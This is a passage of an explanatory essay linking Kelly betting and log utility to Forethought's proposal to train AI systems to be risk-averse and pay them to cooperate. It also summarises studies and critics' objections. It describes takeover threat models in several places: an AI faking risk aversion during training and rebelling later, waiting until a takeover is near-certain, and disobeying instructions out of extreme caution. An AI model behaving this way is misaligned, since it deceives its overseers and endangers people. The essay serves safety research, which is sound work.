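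Shah also offers part of a reply himself. If an agent contains an explicit utility function and maximises it, he expects the agent to pursue goals most of the time, because a function someone has written out must be fairly simple. In a game of 100 flips, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sequences of results after which a bettor might have to choose a stake. Shah's utility function could need a separate entry for each sequence, whereas the single formula ln w applies to all of them.

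The observer also needs to see whether the agent's behaviour changes as the goal requires when its circumstances change. A simple description isn't enough, since "it twitches" is simple too. Suppose a program stakes 20% of its money on every coin at even odds. On a coin with a 60% chance of winning, it bets exactly as a Kelly bettor would. On a 70% coin, a Kelly bettor stakes 40% and the program still stakes 20%, so the observer can tell that the program follows a fixed habit.

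A program that divides the edge by the odds would pass this test. It would fail a harder test with simultaneous bets on two independent 60% coins, because it would stake slightly more than a log utility maximiser. The more kinds of bet log utility predicts correctly, the less likely it is that the agent is following a narrower rule.

### Prescriptive and descriptive uses of the theory

In the comments on SimonM's post, John Wentworth distinguished two ways of using expected utility theory. Someone who uses it prescriptively asks whether maximising expected utility leads to good results. If good results means keeping one's money, it often doesn't, because people with many kinds of utility function would lose everything with probability close to 1. Someone who uses it descriptively asks whether an agent that gets good results must be maximising some expected utility.

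Wentworth thought that an agent presumably must act like an expected utility maximiser, provided that it doesn't throw money away. His example was an agent that tries to maximise its typical long-run wealth, such as its median wealth. A median isn't an average of utilities, so nothing guarantees in advance that this agent will do so. But if it stakes a fixed fraction of its wealth on each bet in a long series, it follows the Kelly rule, as someone with log utility would.

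The distinction answers Demski's earlier question of whether natural selection would design agents that maximise expected money, since such agents almost always go broke after many bets. Wentworth replied that selection might favour expected utility maximisers without favouring all of them. Demski agreed that he had been confusing the two questions. He now expected trading strategies that evolve under something like Kelly's conditions to resemble Kelly bettors. But he thought this explanation sounded "piecemeal and fragile", because it needs one principle for maximising expected utility and another for why some utility functions are rare.

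Wentworth's approach avoids Shah's problem by starting from success at something an observer can measure. A twitching robot doesn't make money on a series of bets, except by accident, so an agent that reliably does so must be responding to the odds. The observer therefore has reason to expect traders who have survived for a long time to bet roughly as Kelly would. But the observer can't tell from this what those traders want, because selection could produce the same behaviour in someone who wants paintings and in someone who just likes winning.

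### Forethought's proposal for AI systems

The same gap between attitudes to money and final goals is central to an AI safety proposal. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill consider misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend and might try to take over the world to achieve them. They suggest paying AI systems to cooperate, and training them to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power so that modest payments are enough. The plan doesn't require anyone to know a system's final goal.

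Payment is hopelessly expensive if utility is linear in resources. A system that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe as payment. The utility function that Forethought recommends has constant absolute risk aversion:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α is the absolute risk aversion, which is 0.01 in the main example. At a wealth of $100, the agent's relative risk aversion is 1, the same as a Kelly bettor's, and it stakes $20.27 on the 60% coin. At a wealth of $10,000 it still stakes $20.27, whereas a Kelly bettor would stake $2,000.

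In Forethought's example, a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the AI unlimited resources and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If the AI cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay, and otherwise it gets nothing. It cooperates for about $394 because the function has a ceiling of 1 and $394 provides 98% of that. A 51% chance of 98% of the maximum is slightly better than a 50% chance of all of it. Spread over time, with the AI discounting future payments at 10% a year, the $394 comes to about 10 cents a day.

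Forethought compares this function with constant relative risk aversion, the family that includes log utility, and with rank-dependent theories like Buchak's. It objects that agents with constant relative risk aversion take bigger risks as they get richer. It also wants utility to have a ceiling, so that no prize is large enough to outweigh a likely payment. Log utility has no ceiling, but members of its family with γ above 1 do.

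### What a log agent would accept

The table shows how the choice of function affects the smallest sure payment an agent would accept instead of an even chance of gaining $1 trillion. If the gamble fails, the agent keeps its starting wealth. The figures are calculated from the formulas, not taken from Forethought.

| Starting wealth | Linear utility | Log utility | Constant absolute risk aversion, α = 0.01 |
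|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $500 billion | $1 million | $69 |
| $100 | $500 billion | $10 million | $69 |
| $10,000 | $500 billion | $100 million | $69 |
| $1 million | $500 billion | $999 million | $69 |
| $1 billion | $500 billion | $30.6 billion | $69 |

To pay off the log agent, someone must bring its wealth up to the geometric mean of what it would have after failure and what it would have after success. While the agent is poor compared with the prize, multiplying its starting wealth by 100 makes the required payment about ten times as large. Nobody could therefore set the right payment without knowing what the agent already owns.

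The log agent also has to trust the offer. If it starts with $100 and thinks there is only a 51% chance of receiving the payment, it wants about $637 billion, not much less than the $980 billion an expected-money maximiser would want. At a 90% chance, it wants about $36 million. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion wants $393 at a 51% chance and $81 at a 90% chance.

If the log agent has no other resources, as in Forethought's original example, rebelling and cooperating both carry some chance of leaving it with nothing. Both then have an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility can't rank one above the other.

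Forethought argues that constant absolute risk aversion is easy to reward accurately, because trainers don't need to know how much wealth an AI has, how much it expects to receive or whether it counts money that goes to its copies. To check whether an AI had log utility, they would need to know all of this. A Kelly bettor's goal is easier to infer than the goals of most bettors with other utility functions if the observer knows the bettor's bankroll, but harder to infer than the goal of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion if the observer doesn't.

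Forethought doesn't think trainers need to hit α = 0.01 exactly. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment in its example would rise to $3.94 million, which developers might still find worth paying to a very capable system. But an AI with an α above about 0.07 would be so cautious that it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

### Could an AI reason its way out of risk aversion?

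Forethought says that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe is unwise by human standards but coherent. This is its reply to the objection that a sophisticated system might notice that the preference seems foolish and change its attitude. An agent with this utility function satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the usual money pumps don't work on it. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter compared the idea to Garrabrant's geometric rationality, the reply was that Garrabrant's approach seems to reject independence, whereas this one is compatible with maximising expected utility.

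The agent also refuses to take a series of bets that it would refuse singly. It accepts or refuses the same bets at every level of wealth, so Samuelson's argument against repeating an unwelcome bet applies in full. For the agent with α = 0.01, Samuelson's lunch bet of losing $100 or winning $200 is as bad as losing about $36 for certain. A hundred such bets are as bad as losing about $3,554, even though the chance of losing money overall is less than 1%. A Kelly bettor, by contrast, sometimes refuses a single bet but accepts a series of them. Forethought counts this against constant relative risk aversion, because an AI that expects many similar choices, or has many copies facing them, might decide to act as if it were risk-neutral.

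This stability comes with behaviour that Rabin thought absurd in people. The agent with α = 0.01 refuses a 50-50 bet that could lose it $70, however much it could win. Forethought accepts this and says that AI systems' attitudes to risk needn't seem sensible to us.

But coherence doesn't guarantee that the attitude will last. Suppose a system wants paperclips, is risk-neutral about them and can always turn an extra dollar into the same number of them. If it reasons correctly, it must also be risk-neutral about money. Forethought recognises this and conjectures that training the system to be risk-averse about resources would change how it values paperclips, since otherwise the training would have to make it irrational or badly mistaken about the world. If the training instead led it to expect that large sums would buy few extra paperclips, it would be like the collector, and would stop being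 risk-averse as soon as it learned otherwise.

### Training and testing risk aversion

Some current AI models already show mild risk aversion. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid risk at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT 5.6 Sol from nothing to about 8%. Two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. All of these models are far less risk-averse than Forethought wants. An agent with α = 0.01 would value an even chance of $10 million at $69, giving up almost all of its expected value. Because a model's risk aversion can grow with the stakes, an observer who measures it at low stakes can misjudge it at high ones.

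This matters because nobody can safely train a system on real chances to take over the world. Forethought suggests using small gambles with real money, such as a choice between a sure $4 and a 50% chance of $10, and letting the AI decide how to spend its winnings. Trainers could keep the prizes below $1,000 and then test the system with prizes of up to $100,000, though even those are far smaller than the stakes of a takeover.

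In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) used hypothetical choices to test whether a small language model, Qwen3-8B, could learn risk aversion from low-stakes gambles and apply it to astronomically high stakes. Before training, the model picked the safe option, called "cooperate", 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to around 70%, and two other methods raised it to 52% and 39%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that risk aversion can carry over to much higher stakes, but not yet reliably enough to act as a failsafe. Even at 70%, a model facing ten independent choices would cooperate in all of them less than 3% of the time.

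In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing the attitude instead of demonstrating it. They wrote short first-person "constitutions" with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They then used a copy of the model with the constitution in its instructions to teach a copy without it. Training used open-ended situations, without the numerical menus that appear in the tests.

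The results depended heavily on the model. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the test, their best versions of two Qwen models made the right choice in 90% and 95% of cases on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on examples in the original format. On two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, an unintended effect.

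Some test questions were close to the point of indifference. An agent with α = 0.01 values an even chance of $100 at about $38, so it should take the gamble over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on all of these questions. It had learned to avoid risk without learning the utility function its trainers intended, much as a bettor can avoid large stakes without following the Kelly rule.

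### Objections to the proposal

Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* doubt that training would work on the systems that matter most. A misaligned system that understood its situation could fake risk aversion during training and rebel later. A truly risk-averse AI might also wait until a takeover was almost certain to succeed. Forethought concedes that payments can't restrain a system that thinks it is more likely to win than to get paid. Forethought hopes that less powerful systems will accept deals first and help make their successors safe.

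One critic would prefer AI systems that attempt takeovers early and fail, because people would take a failed attempt more seriously than complicated laboratory evidence. The reply is that a system would attempt a takeover only if it had some real chance of success, perhaps above 1%, and that this is a large risk to take for a warning. The critic still thought failed takeovers would be much stronger evidence, but agreed that risk-averse systems would probably be better overall than risk-neutral ones.

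Another critic argues that such extreme caution is incompatible with good motives, because an AI that helps to run a company with trillions of dollars, or tries to solve an important safety problem, has to take some risks to get the resources it needs. Forethought's own example has a similar problem. An AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones gives up a near certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones, much as a Kelly bettor refuses any risk of ruin. Forethought advises against giving this attitude to an AI whose only aim is to maximise welfare, since such an AI might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of disaster. It thinks the attitude fits better with an AI that aims to follow instructions within fixed limits.

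Forethought also suggests learning what an AI wants by giving it money and seeing what it buys. A Kelly bettor and the collector might place the same bets, but only the collector would spend the winnings on paintings. In the LessWrong discussion, a defender of the proposal describes a version in which anyone with access to an AI could give it a sum, promise that it would face no consequences and instruct it to donate the money to a particular charity. Spending the money on something else would be evidence of misalignment. The test works only if the AI believes the promise, and one critic worries that training might produce systems too cautious to accept any deal.
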